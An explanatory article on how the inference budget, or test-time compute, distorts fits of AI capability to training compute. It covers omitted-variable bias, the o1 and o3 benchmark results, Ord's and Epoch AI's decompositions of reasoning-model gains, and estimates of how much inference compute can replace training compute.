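# Inference Budgets as a Hidden Variable in Fits of AI Capability to Training Compute

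## Fitting capability to training compute, and where the inference budget enters

A fit of AI capability to training compute is a line or curve drawn through data on many AI models, with each model's training compute on one axis and a measure of its capability on the other. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. For language models, researchers usually estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens in the training text. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, typically a short word or part of a longer one. Researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. A model's score is the percentage it gets right.

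Since late 2024, scores have also depended on the inference budget, or test-time compute, which is how much computation a model may spend on each task. Most of the datasets behind the fits leave this budget out or mix several budgets together, which changes what the fitted numbers mean.

### What the fits look like

Developers want to know how capable a model a given training budget will produce. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) addresses that question by fitting the accuracy of finished models to the logarithm of their pre-training compute. Forecasters want to turn projections of compute into projections of ability. The post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares estimates of various models' training compute with the length of task they complete half the time, and finds that ten times the compute went with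 about five times the length. This fit has no term for the computation the models used on those tasks.

The more familiar examples use benchmark scores. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold rise in training compute goes with about 12 more percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, the figure is about 17 points, with much more scatter. The data come from Epoch AI, the research institute that published the analysis. Its table lists Llama 2-70B at 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP and 25% on GPQA Diamond, and Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 51%. The table also includes the prompt and sampling settings, but not how many tokens each model wrote. That omission probably mattered little when most models answered the same prompt at roughly similar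 length.

A percentage cannot rise forever, so the slope in points holds only over the middle of the range. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve in log compute, flat near the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. Analysts therefore often work with an open-ended capability scale behind the scores and fit a straight line to that:

C = k log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, and k is the gain in capability from each tenfold rise in training compute, with logarithms to base 10. The term b covers everything else, such as better data, architectures and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation with a capability scale estimated from many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI lists Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B at the same 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, yet they score 38% and 45% on GPQA Diamond, so b must account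 for the difference. Forecasters interpret a year-to-year rise in b as algorithmic progress, meaning the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. A rise of Δb lets a developer reach the old capability with 10^(Δb/k) times less training compute.

There is some theory behind the logarithm. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, start from the finding that a model's loss L, its average error in predicting the next token, falls as a power of training compute: L = A F^(−α). The chance of getting one token right is roughly e^(−L), so a task that needs n right tokens in a row succeeds with probability e^(−nL). When errors are rare, the failure rate ε is about nL, which gives

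log(1/ε) ≈ α log F − log(nA)

This is a straight line in log F. The derivation treats tokens as independent, ignores the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and does not include an inference budget. Longer answers often help the models that now lead most benchmarks, but the derivation, taken literally, implies that longer answers are riskier, because every extra token is another chance to fail.

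### Ways to spend an inference budget

Those models are reasoning models, which are language models trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes how DeepSeek's R1 model learned to backtrack and correct its own mistakes from rewards based on the final answer, with no reward for the quality of the intermediate steps. The steps use tokens, so a reasoning model has a larger inference budget than an older model even before anyone adjusts the budget.

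Users usually adjust the inference budget through an effort setting. The user picks low, medium or high, the software typically passes that choice on as a line of instructions, and the model writes a shorter or longer chain of reasoning. Models learn to do this in training. One method applies a penalty for each token and makes it heavier when the instruction asks for low effort. The weights are the same at every setting, so changing the effort changes the inference budget but not the training compute. Raschka treats model size and effort as separate variables, and shows that a smaller model at high effort sometimes matches a larger one at low effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family came in three sizes with five or six effort settings each. Anyone compiling a dataset with one row per model has to pick one of those settings or accept the choice of whoever ran the test. Ho and colleagues' data include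 the budget in the names of some entries, such as "o3-high" and "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)".

Longer thinking is one of several ways to spend. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software in repeated steps, can make more use of its tools: run more searches, execute more code, test a result before submitting it. A tester can allow repeated attempts with feedback after each failure. Or the tester can draw many samples in parallel and choose among them by majority vote or with a verifier, a program or second model that checks answers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that these mechanisms can scale very differently. Parallel samples are the easiest to analyse. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent samples is right is

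1 − (1 − p)^K

Pass@k is the average of this quantity over a benchmark. It overstates what a user gets, because samples from one model tend to share mistakes and someone still has to recognise the right answer.

Testers count the budget in tokens, money, time or FLOP, and the units do not convert cleanly. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so equal token budgets give a large model far more arithmetic than a small one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) equalises the arithmetic instead. Its budget of 140 billion FLOP per token allows one sample from a model with 70 billion parameters, and by the same rule would allow ten from a model with 7 billion. A budget in money depends on the provider's prices. It can also cover costs outside the model, such as the experiments that an agent runs, and METR, a research organisation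 that tests AI agents, argues in a 2026 review of capability metrics that an ideal measure would include them. Time depends on the hardware, and drawing samples in parallel adds very little to it.

Defining an inference budget takes more than choosing a unit. METR points out that giving every task the same allowance differs from keeping the same average but giving more to the hard tasks. The score one hour into a day-long run is also not equivalent to the score of a one-hour run, because an agent told its limit can plan for it.

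Compute per task can also grow because models take on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from growth in compute per unit of work. A model that uses ten times the tokens on a task ten times as large has not gained capability from the larger budget. The two kinds of growth are easier to tell apart on a benchmark with fixed tasks than in a series whose tasks grow with the models, where tokens per task reflects both.

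### Leaving the budget out of the equation

Let T stand for the inference budget. The simplest equation with both inputs is

C = k log F + g log T + b

where g is the gain from each tenfold rise in the budget. Both terms have empirical support: an analysis in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that models with more training compute score higher at any given token budget.

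Suppose this equation is true and an analyst fits C to log F alone. The slope of a least-squares line is Cov(log F, C) / Var(log F), the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. Putting the true equation in place of C, with b constant, gives

Cov(log F, C) = k Var(log F) + g Cov(log F, log T)

and dividing by the variance gives the fitted slope:

k + g Cov(log F, log T) / Var(log F)

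Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. The ratio in it is the slope of log T on log F, or the average number of tenfold increases in inference budget that accompany a tenfold increase in training compute. If budgets are unrelated to training compute, the ratio is zero, and the omission adds scatter without biasing the slope of the fitted line. If models with more training compute also had larger budgets, the fitted line is too steep.

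The fitted slope can also be too shallow. Roberts and colleagues draw more samples from small models than from large ones so that every model uses the same amount of inference compute. If an analyst used scores from such a test and measured the budget in samples, the budget would covary negatively with training compute, and the analyst would underestimate k.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that C = log10 F + 0.7 log10 T, so k is 1, g is 0.7 and b is always zero, and that F and T each rise tenfold a year.

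| Invented data | F (FLOP) | T (tokens per task) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 10^24 | 10^3 | 26.1 |
| Year 1 | 10^25 | 10^4 | 27.8 |
| Year 2 | 10^26 | 10^5 | 29.5 |

Capability rises by 1.7 for each tenfold rise in F, and a fit on F alone returns exactly that slope, with no scatter to indicate a problem. If training compute then grows another hundredfold, to 10^28 FLOP, while the inference budget stays at 10^5 tokens, the fitted line predicts a gain of 3.4, but the true gain is 2.0.

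The figure of 1.7 correctly summarizes the past, and it would work for forecasting as long as inference budgets kept growing tenfold with every tenfold increase in training compute. It becomes misleading once budgets stop growing at that rate. Redwood Research gives a reason to expect that they will. A developer can spread the cost of training over all later use, but the user pays for inference on every task, and at some price the model is no longer worth running.

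Analysts who estimate algorithmic progress often fix the slope instead, using a value from older models or from one family of models that share a training recipe. In the example that slope would be 1, the true k. Training compute then accounts for a gain of 1.0 a year and leaves 0.7 a year unexplained. The formula 10^(Δb/k) converts that remainder into algorithmic progress of 10^0.7, or about 5 times a year, even though no algorithm in the example has changed.

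Working out how to train models to use a long chain of reasoning was an algorithmic advance, and Denain counts DeepSeek-R1's lead over older models of equal training compute as a sign of algorithmic progress. But the advance is weaker support for the estimated yearly rate of progress. Training compute was a serviceable measure of the resources a capability required while running the model took little compute. If a model reaches an old score with a fifth of the training compute and many times the tokens per task, extra inference compute offsets part of the saving. A fit without T also combines the one-time discovery that makes larger inference budgets useful with a rise in those budgets that continues for years afterwards.

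Recording T would not by itself fix the example. Log F and log T rise by equal amounts there, so a regression on both cannot separate k from g, and any pair that sums to 1.7 fits equally well. Real data have a milder form of the same problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, and noted that larger inference budgets, heavier use of reinforcement learning and the writing of reasoning tokens all came within the same few months. The fourth measure, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, as one would expect if budgets drove much of the acceleration elsewhere. However, Epoch AI also suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at such conditions, and it had only about a year of earlier data for that measure.

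The cleaner method is to run one model at several inference budgets. This keeps F and b fixed, so the rise in the score gives g for that model directly.

### Why a plateau would settle the matter

Such runs produce a capability curve, the model's score as a function of its inference budget. Some curves rise and then flatten. If a model gains nothing beyond 10^5 tokens, every tester who allows at least that many will get the same score, which is a natural candidate for the model's capability. According to METR's review, a single score at a fixed level of spending is enough for most purposes if the curve flattens reliably and early. The simple equation C = k log F + b also becomes usable again, with plateau scores as C, because those scores don't depend on T.

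Many published curves look log-linear instead: each tenfold rise in the budget adds about the same number of points. For a given model the fuller equation then reads

C = (k log F + b) + g log T

and C has no upper limit. Moving from 10^4 to 10^5 tokens adds g, moving to 10^6 adds g again, and no budget stands out as the right one for a measurement. It is tempting to treat the part in brackets as the capability of the model itself. But that part is only the value of C at T = 1, and it depends on the unit. A tester who counts in thousands of tokens gets a figure higher by 3g for the same model.

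The tester could stop when further spending is no longer worthwhile. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains why that point always comes. A straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis means that costs must grow exponentially to keep gains constant. Each extra dollar therefore buys less than the one before, and the return eventually falls below any minimum the tester sets. But the score depends on that minimum, and somebody who values the task more highly will set a lower one and report a higher capability.

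If all models had the same g, this would be a mild problem. With every model tested at the same budget, changing that budget would shift all scores by the same constant, so the gaps between models would be the same at 10^4 tokens as at 10^6. When g differs between models, the gaps grow or shrink with the budget, and the order of two models can reverse.

A plateau can also come from the test or from how the inference budget is spent, rather than from the model itself. Percentage scores cannot exceed 100, so a curve that flattens there has reached the limit of the test. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), which METR quotes, found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept rising over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples, often close to log-linearly. When majority voting or a reward model (a model trained to grade answers) had to select the answer,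 the gains stopped after several hundred samples. Whether the same model plateaus can therefore depend on the procedure used.

### When g is not a constant

The correction derived above assumes a single g for all models and tasks. Zhao doubts that one exists and expects g to vary with the task, the verifier and the way the system spends its budget. One reason he gives is that the returns to more inference depend on the base model's skill. A model far too weak for a task mostly repeats its failures when it tries again, and one that nearly always succeeds has little left to gain, but the returns are large for models in between.

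The formula for parallel samples supports his claim. With p = 0.1, going from one sample to ten raises the chance of at least one success from 10% to 65%. With p = 0.001, it raises the chance from 0.1% to only 1%. Going from 100 to 1,000 samples barely helps on the easier task, where success was already almost certain, but raises the chance on the harder one from about 10% to 63%. Neither task has a constant slope, and a benchmark that contains both will show a blend of their slopes that depends on how many of each its makers happened to include.

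This matters for the fits because g may well change with training compute itself. Give each model its own value g_i, and suppose that a careful tester holds T equal for all of them. The slope on log F is then

k + log T × Cov(log F, g_i) / Var(log F)

Fixing the inference budget does not remove the extra term. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that g rises by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in training compute. The slope will then be k + 0.3 if models are compared at 10^3 tokens, and k + 0.6 if the same models are compared at 10^6 tokens. Two research groups could both hold the budget constant and report it, and still disagree about how much training compute improves capability.

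It would be better to have a joint law, an equation that gives capability for any combination of training and inference compute and lets the benefit of adding one depend on the amount of the other. Roberts and colleagues have fitted one for repeated sampling. In one version, they add a term for the number of samples to a standard equation for training loss. In another, the spread of success probabilities across questions varies with the model's size and training data, so the benefit of an extra sample varies too. They fitted both to 106 small models, none larger than about 900 million parameters, on eight simple tasks. These models do not write long chains of reasoning. Fogelson and colleagues, writing three months later about scaling in general, still list a joint training-inference law as work to be done. Published estimates of how much inference compute replaces a given amount of training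 compute therefore hold only for particular models, tasks and ways of using inference compute.

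## How much of the first reasoning models' gain came from longer thinking

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and compared it with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, while o1 solved 74%. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but o1 also used many more tokens on each problem, since OpenAI ran it at the maximum setting for test-time compute unless it stated otherwise. A fit of capability to training compute has no term for these extra tokens, so it attributes the whole 62-point gain to an improvement in the model.

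### The o1 charts

The announcement included two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one plotted against the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other against test-time compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and in both charts the points lie close to a straight line.

On a logarithmic axis, each step of equal length multiplies the compute by the same factor. Forethought describes three ways a better model could show up on a chart of scores against compute with such an axis. Its line could lie further to the left, which means it reaches the same scores with less compute, by a constant factor. The line could be steeper, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds more points. It could also flatten at a higher level, which means the model reaches scores that its predecessor could not reach with any amount of compute. A single high score is not evidence for any of these, because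 an older model with a much larger budget might have reached it too.

OpenAI left the numbers off both horizontal axes. Readers could still work out ratios from the tick marks, and each chart appears to span a factor of about 100. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Toby Ord, 2025) reproduces a later version with relative numbers on the axes, which confirms that factor. But without knowing how many tokens or dollars a given score took, nobody outside OpenAI could add GPT-4o or a competitor's model to the chart, or compare the compute needed to move along each axis. The straight line was also weak evidence that o1 used its tokens well, because repeated sampling from ordinary models produces a similar line, as Forethought points out.

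The nonprofit ARC Prize tested the preview version of o1 on ARC-AGI, its benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. In *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it reported that o1-preview solved 21.2% of the public puzzles and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 21%, but o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per puzzle and Claude 0.3. ARC Prize concluded that once test-time compute varies, "there is no objective way to report a single benchmark score". OpenAI's own announcement had already reported different scores for o1 on the same test, the AIME: 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000.

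### One model with two published scores

The best-known early case came three months later, with a preview of o3, the successor to o1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that, on the same 100 semi-private puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times the compute. That is a gain of about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, the smaller run cost $26 per puzzle and the larger one $4,560. A dataset with one row per model can include only one of the two scores.

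Comparing o3 with o1 was hard because the published results for the two models did not overlap in cost, so readers could not tell how much of the improvement would have remained at equal spending. Forethought noted that even the cheaper o3 run used more than ten times the compute of the cheapest o1 run, and that the expensive one used more than 1,000 times as much. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the benchmark's public training set. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, it partly resolved the question by reporting that o3 outperformed o1 at equal latency and cost, and that o3's performance kept improving when it was allowed to think longer (OpenAI, 2025).

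The released o3 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, 82% of them correctly. ARC Prize kept that result off its leaderboard because there were too few answers, and noted that the missing puzzles tended to be ones that weaker models also failed. By the spring of 2025, an entry labelled "o3" could reasonably carry any of four scores between 41% and 87.5%.

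### Ord's decomposition

Separating the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking requires a reasoning model, its base model, and scores for the reasoning model at several token counts. OpenAI had not published such data for o1, so Ord used Epoch AI's benchmark runs of two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is that version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training.

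Ord first plots Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at each setting against the average number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, and draws a straight line through the points. Ord then marks the base model on the same chart at its own token count, where it falls a little below the line. The vertical gap between the base model and the line is the effect of reinforcement learning when both models write answers of the same length. The rest of the gain comes from moving along the line to the longest chains of reasoning.

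On MATH Level 5, the gap was 6 percentage points. Moving along the line to the longest chains, which had about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's answers, added another 28 points. Ord repeated the analysis on GPQA Diamond and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
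| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The straight-line approximation matters most on Mock AIME, where the base model scored near the bottom of the range. An S-shaped curve there attributes more of the gain to training, but Ord found that longer chains still accounted for most of the gain whichever S-curve he fitted. The assumption that the base model stayed the same between the two releases threatens his conclusion less. If Anthropic had also improved the base model, some of the gap at equal tokens would come from that improvement, and reinforcement learning would have contributed even less.

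A more serious limit is that all three rows come from one pair of models, and the shape of the curve varies. *ReasonLab* (2026), a test of prompting methods on multiple-choice questions, found a large gain when reasoning was switched on and little further gain after that. The initial gain was six times as large for GPT-5.4 as for Claude Sonnet 4. At medium effort the models used only 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens they were allowed, so raising the limit could hardly have changed their answers. Ord avoids that problem by counting the tokens models actually wrote instead of the limits testers set. But a straight line fitted to data like *ReasonLab*'s would still misstate where the gain came from.

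### What further reinforcement learning buys

The decomposition covers only the step from a base model to its first reasoning version. To estimate the return on more reinforcement learning after that, Ord went back to the o1 charts. On the AIME, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. By this rule, matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

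The figure in the rule is rounded. A gain of 33 points over two orders of magnitude is 16.5 points per tenfold rise, and at that rate going from 20% to 80% takes about 3.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 4,300. A small change in the slope read off the chart therefore more than halves the answer. Ord's supporting evidence is still broadly consistent with the rule. An OpenAI chart of o1 and o3 during training shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude. The o3 model had about ten times the reinforcement learning of o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times o3's reinforcement learning, and Ord had no published figure for that.

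Developers had been able to ignore the poor return on reinforcement learning because they started with so little of it. Most training compute still went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pre-training. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached equal compute in July 2025. Ord also combined the rule with an older estimate of how much inference compute can substitute for training compute, and concluded that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He expected most later progress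 from this kind of model to require more tokens per task.

The main published reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts that for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, using more inference is often more efficient than doing more reinforcement learning. It objects to the 10,000-fold figure because that figure rests on slopes read from a few points on charts without absolute numbers. The relative labels that Ord found partly address this objection by establishing the width of each chart, but the charts still have few points, and outsiders still cannot see some details of the training.

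Epoch AI's stronger argument is that the slope depends on the training method. In a study of reinforcement learning at much smaller scales, a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a standard algorithm, on comparable benchmarks. Doubling the slope of o1's training chart would make it match the slope of the inference chart, eliminating Ord's penalty. Nobody has shown that this happened at the scale of o3, but OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning more efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost. The o1 chart may therefore reflect an early, inefficient method.

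Epoch AI also disputes that the extra inference cost lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold in eight months. This weakens the case for a permanent burden on users, but it doesn't change the decomposition, because models' scores in 2025 still depended on the tokens they used that year.

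### Reasoning training as a compute-equivalent gain

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had studied the same models in terms of training compute. They estimated a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the benefit of some other improvement. They first fitted an S-curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the reasoning model's non-reasoning counterpart.

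On GPQA Diamond, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to training with about 9 times as much compute. Estimates for the Claude pair ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think developers used less than 20% more training compute on these reasoning models than on their counterparts, so nearly all of the tenfold gain would count as algorithmic progress. The gain varied widely by benchmark. With a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a compute-equivalent gain four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no benefit from reasoning.

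Their S-curve has no term for the inference budget, so the factor of ten holds only for the budgets Epoch AI tested. Ho and Berg acknowledge this, noting that versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with larger token budgets tended to show larger gains. They also warn that the curve understates the gain from reasoning. Newer GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, so a curve fitted to compute alone is too steep and converts a given rise in score into too little compute.

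Ho and Berg also split the gain, and their result seems to conflict with Ord's. They credited training with the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off, and test-time scaling with the further gain from turning it on. The two parts were about equal, which for a tenfold total gain means a factor of about 3.2 each.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ord's line for MATH Level 5 rises about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so if the no-thinking version lies on that line, the extra length accounts for 6 to 9 points, at least as much as the 6-point gain Ord found at equal tokens. Ho and Berg's method attributes both gains to training, while Ord's attributes the gain from extra length to inference. *Spontaneous reasoning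 reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) found that models often reason even when asked for only the final answer. It also found that, in about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline changed which model gained more from reasoning.

The two analyses also measure shares on different scales. Ord divides up the gain in percentage points, while Ho and Berg divide it up in the logarithm of a hypothetical amount of training compute. The S-curve that relates the two scales is nonlinear, so the shares could differ even if both analyses used the same baseline.

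### Whether training or tokens should get the credit

Ord's method changes the model first and lengthens the answers second. The same total can be divided in the opposite order. Write B for the base model's score and R for the reasoning model's, each at a short or a long budget. Then the total gain is

R(long) − B(short) = [R(short) − B(short)] + [R(long) − R(short)]

and it is equally

R(long) − B(short) = [B(long) − B(short)] + [R(long) − B(long)]

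The first line is Ord's. On MATH Level 5, it attributes 6 points to training and 28 to tokens. The second attributes to tokens only the gain the base model could have made with them. If the base model gains nothing from a longer budget, all 34 points go to training. The Shapley value from game theory averages over the two orders, and would then attribute 20 points to training and 14 to tokens. All three divisions fit the same scores.

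The second line depends on how well a model without reasoning training can use a large budget, and such models use one poorly on contest mathematics. When OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 samples from GPT-4o on the AIME, its score rose from 9.3% to 13.4%. In *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), GPT-4o scored 12.2% on AIME problems when it answered directly. Its score was 13.3% with the best of eight samples, 9.2% when it refined its own answers, and 15.6% with an agent workflow, the best method tried. On the same problems, o1-preview scored 44% and o1-mini 62%.

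Agents show a similar pattern. Anthropic ran both Claude models on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and varied the number of steps they could take. The two scored about the same with few steps, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet pulled ahead as the number of steps grew. A test limited to a few steps would have shown almost no gain from the newer training.

A base model does much better with a large inference budget on tasks where a program can check the answer. ARC Prize describes an entry by Ryan Greenblatt in which GPT-4o wrote 2,048 candidate programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle and software tested them against the puzzle's worked examples. The entry scored 43%, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 9% on the public puzzles and 5% on the semi-private ones. Most of this gain came from inference, without any reasoning training. B(long) therefore depends on the task and on how the inference budget is used,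 as well as on the model.

Training can also take over work that people previously built into the inference procedure. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a version of o1 that entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Its engineers had it write thousands of programs per problem, group them by behaviour and rank the groups before submitting 50. It scored 213 points, and 362 when allowed 10,000 submissions. A later checkpoint of o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions, chosen as the samples on which it had spent the most compute. It had learned in training to write a slow but reliable solution and check its faster one against it, though this checking still uses tokens every time the model runs.

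The measurements indicate that at the base model's answer length, the first Claude reasoning model would have kept only a small part of its advantage over the base model on the two mathematics tests and somewhat over a third on GPQA Diamond. Evidence from GPT-4o suggests that the base model would have gained little on contest mathematics from thinking longer without the training. Most of the improvement needed both the training and the longer thinking, so no experiment can attribute it to just one of them. Whether to call all of it algorithmic progress or inference scaling is therefore a matter of convention.

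Forecasters can avoid the choice by asking what would happen to scores if inference budgets stopped growing. To answer that, they need the whole capability curve of each new generation, measured at overlapping token counts, because more reinforcement learning might raise the curve, steepen it or extend it to longer chains of thought. Released models are a poor substitute for a controlled test, since each generation also brings changes in pre-training and data. Ho and Berg could not be sure which base model o3 came from, so they used GPT-4o but thought GPT-4.1 was very possible.

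## How much inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute

When a score depends on both training compute and the inference budget, a developer can make up for less of one with more of the other. In the equation C = k log F + g log T + b, a tenfold cut in training compute F lowers the score C by k, and raising log T, the log of the inference budget, by k/g restores it. The exchange rate k/g is therefore the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute. With a reliable value for k/g, an analyst could make scores from different inference budgets comparable by fitting capability to log F + (g/k) log T instead of log F alone.

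### Two estimates from before reasoning models

Jones (2021) made the first clean measurement of this tradeoff in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, training about 200 agents to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The agents used AlphaZero, an algorithm that combines a neural network with a tree search. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations, and the network steers it towards promising ones. The size of the tree is the inference budget, and a tester can change it without retraining the network. Jones saved snapshots of the agents throughout training and tested a selection on a 9×9 board with trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

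An agent trained with ten times more compute played equally well with about 15 times less test-time compute. The exchange rate was therefore about 1.18 orders of magnitude of test-time compute for each order of magnitude of training compute. Few other factors could have distorted this figure, because every agent learned by the same algorithm and played the same game. Jones suggests that the trade works because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. The range was limited, since at this rate going from 1 node to 512 replaces about 200 times the training compute, and an agent already using one node cannot reduce its test-time compute any further.

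Language models offer more ways to make this trade. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson reviewed the main ones for Epoch AI in 2023. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of the ranges of training and inference compute over which each technique works, in orders of magnitude. The last column here divides the inference range by the training range.

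| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning (removing unneeded weights) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

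Villalobos and Atkinson had no figure for chain of thought, which reasoning models rely on. Their rule of thumb was that a developer can cut either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude by increasing the other by somewhat more than one. Later writers usually say that one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace one order of magnitude of training compute.

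### Why the trade-off curve is L-shaped

A constant exchange rate could not satisfy that rule in both directions. If 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute always replaced one of training compute, saving one order of magnitude of inference would require only 0.83 orders of magnitude more training. Both trades can require more than one order of magnitude only if the exchange rate gets worse as a developer moves away from the starting point in either direction.

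An iso-capability curve joins all the combinations of training and inference compute that produce the same score. On logarithmic axes, with training compute horizontal and inference compute vertical, the simple equation gives a straight line with slope −k/g. Villalobos and Atkinson instead drew L-shaped curves, on which an exchange rate describes only the stretch between the two arms. Towards the left, each further cut in training compute takes more inference compute to offset, until the curve turns vertical at the model's plateau. Towards the right, the curve flattens because each task already uses the minimum possible inference compute, which more training cannot reduce.

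The range over which extra inference compute keeps helping depends on the task. In Villalobos and Atkinson's table, repeated sampling stays useful across six orders of magnitude of inference compute when answers are easy to check, but only about one and a half when they are not.

### A 2026 estimate from public benchmark data

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis for MIRI extended the estimate to reasoning models. The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks most new models, and the training compute figures came mostly from Epoch AI's estimates. The main comparison covered four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, a test of reasoning over long documents, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

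Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and divided the observed range of token counts into eight bands. For each combination of training band and token band, Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten highest scores. A line through the averages for one training band serves as a capability curve for models with that amount of training compute.

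On GPQA Diamond, the curve for models trained with about 10^25 FLOP crosses a score of 70% at 111,300 tokens, and the curve for models trained with about 10^24 FLOP crosses it at 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but that is an arithmetic error. The ratio is about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, while 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25.

The corrected rate of 1.16 is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range and almost equals Jones's 1.18. The close match is probably luck, because the training-compute bands are too wide to support such precision. If the two labels refer to the bands that start at 10^24 and 10^25, the models in them could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude in training compute, and the same token counts would then imply an exchange rate between 0.8 and 2.3.

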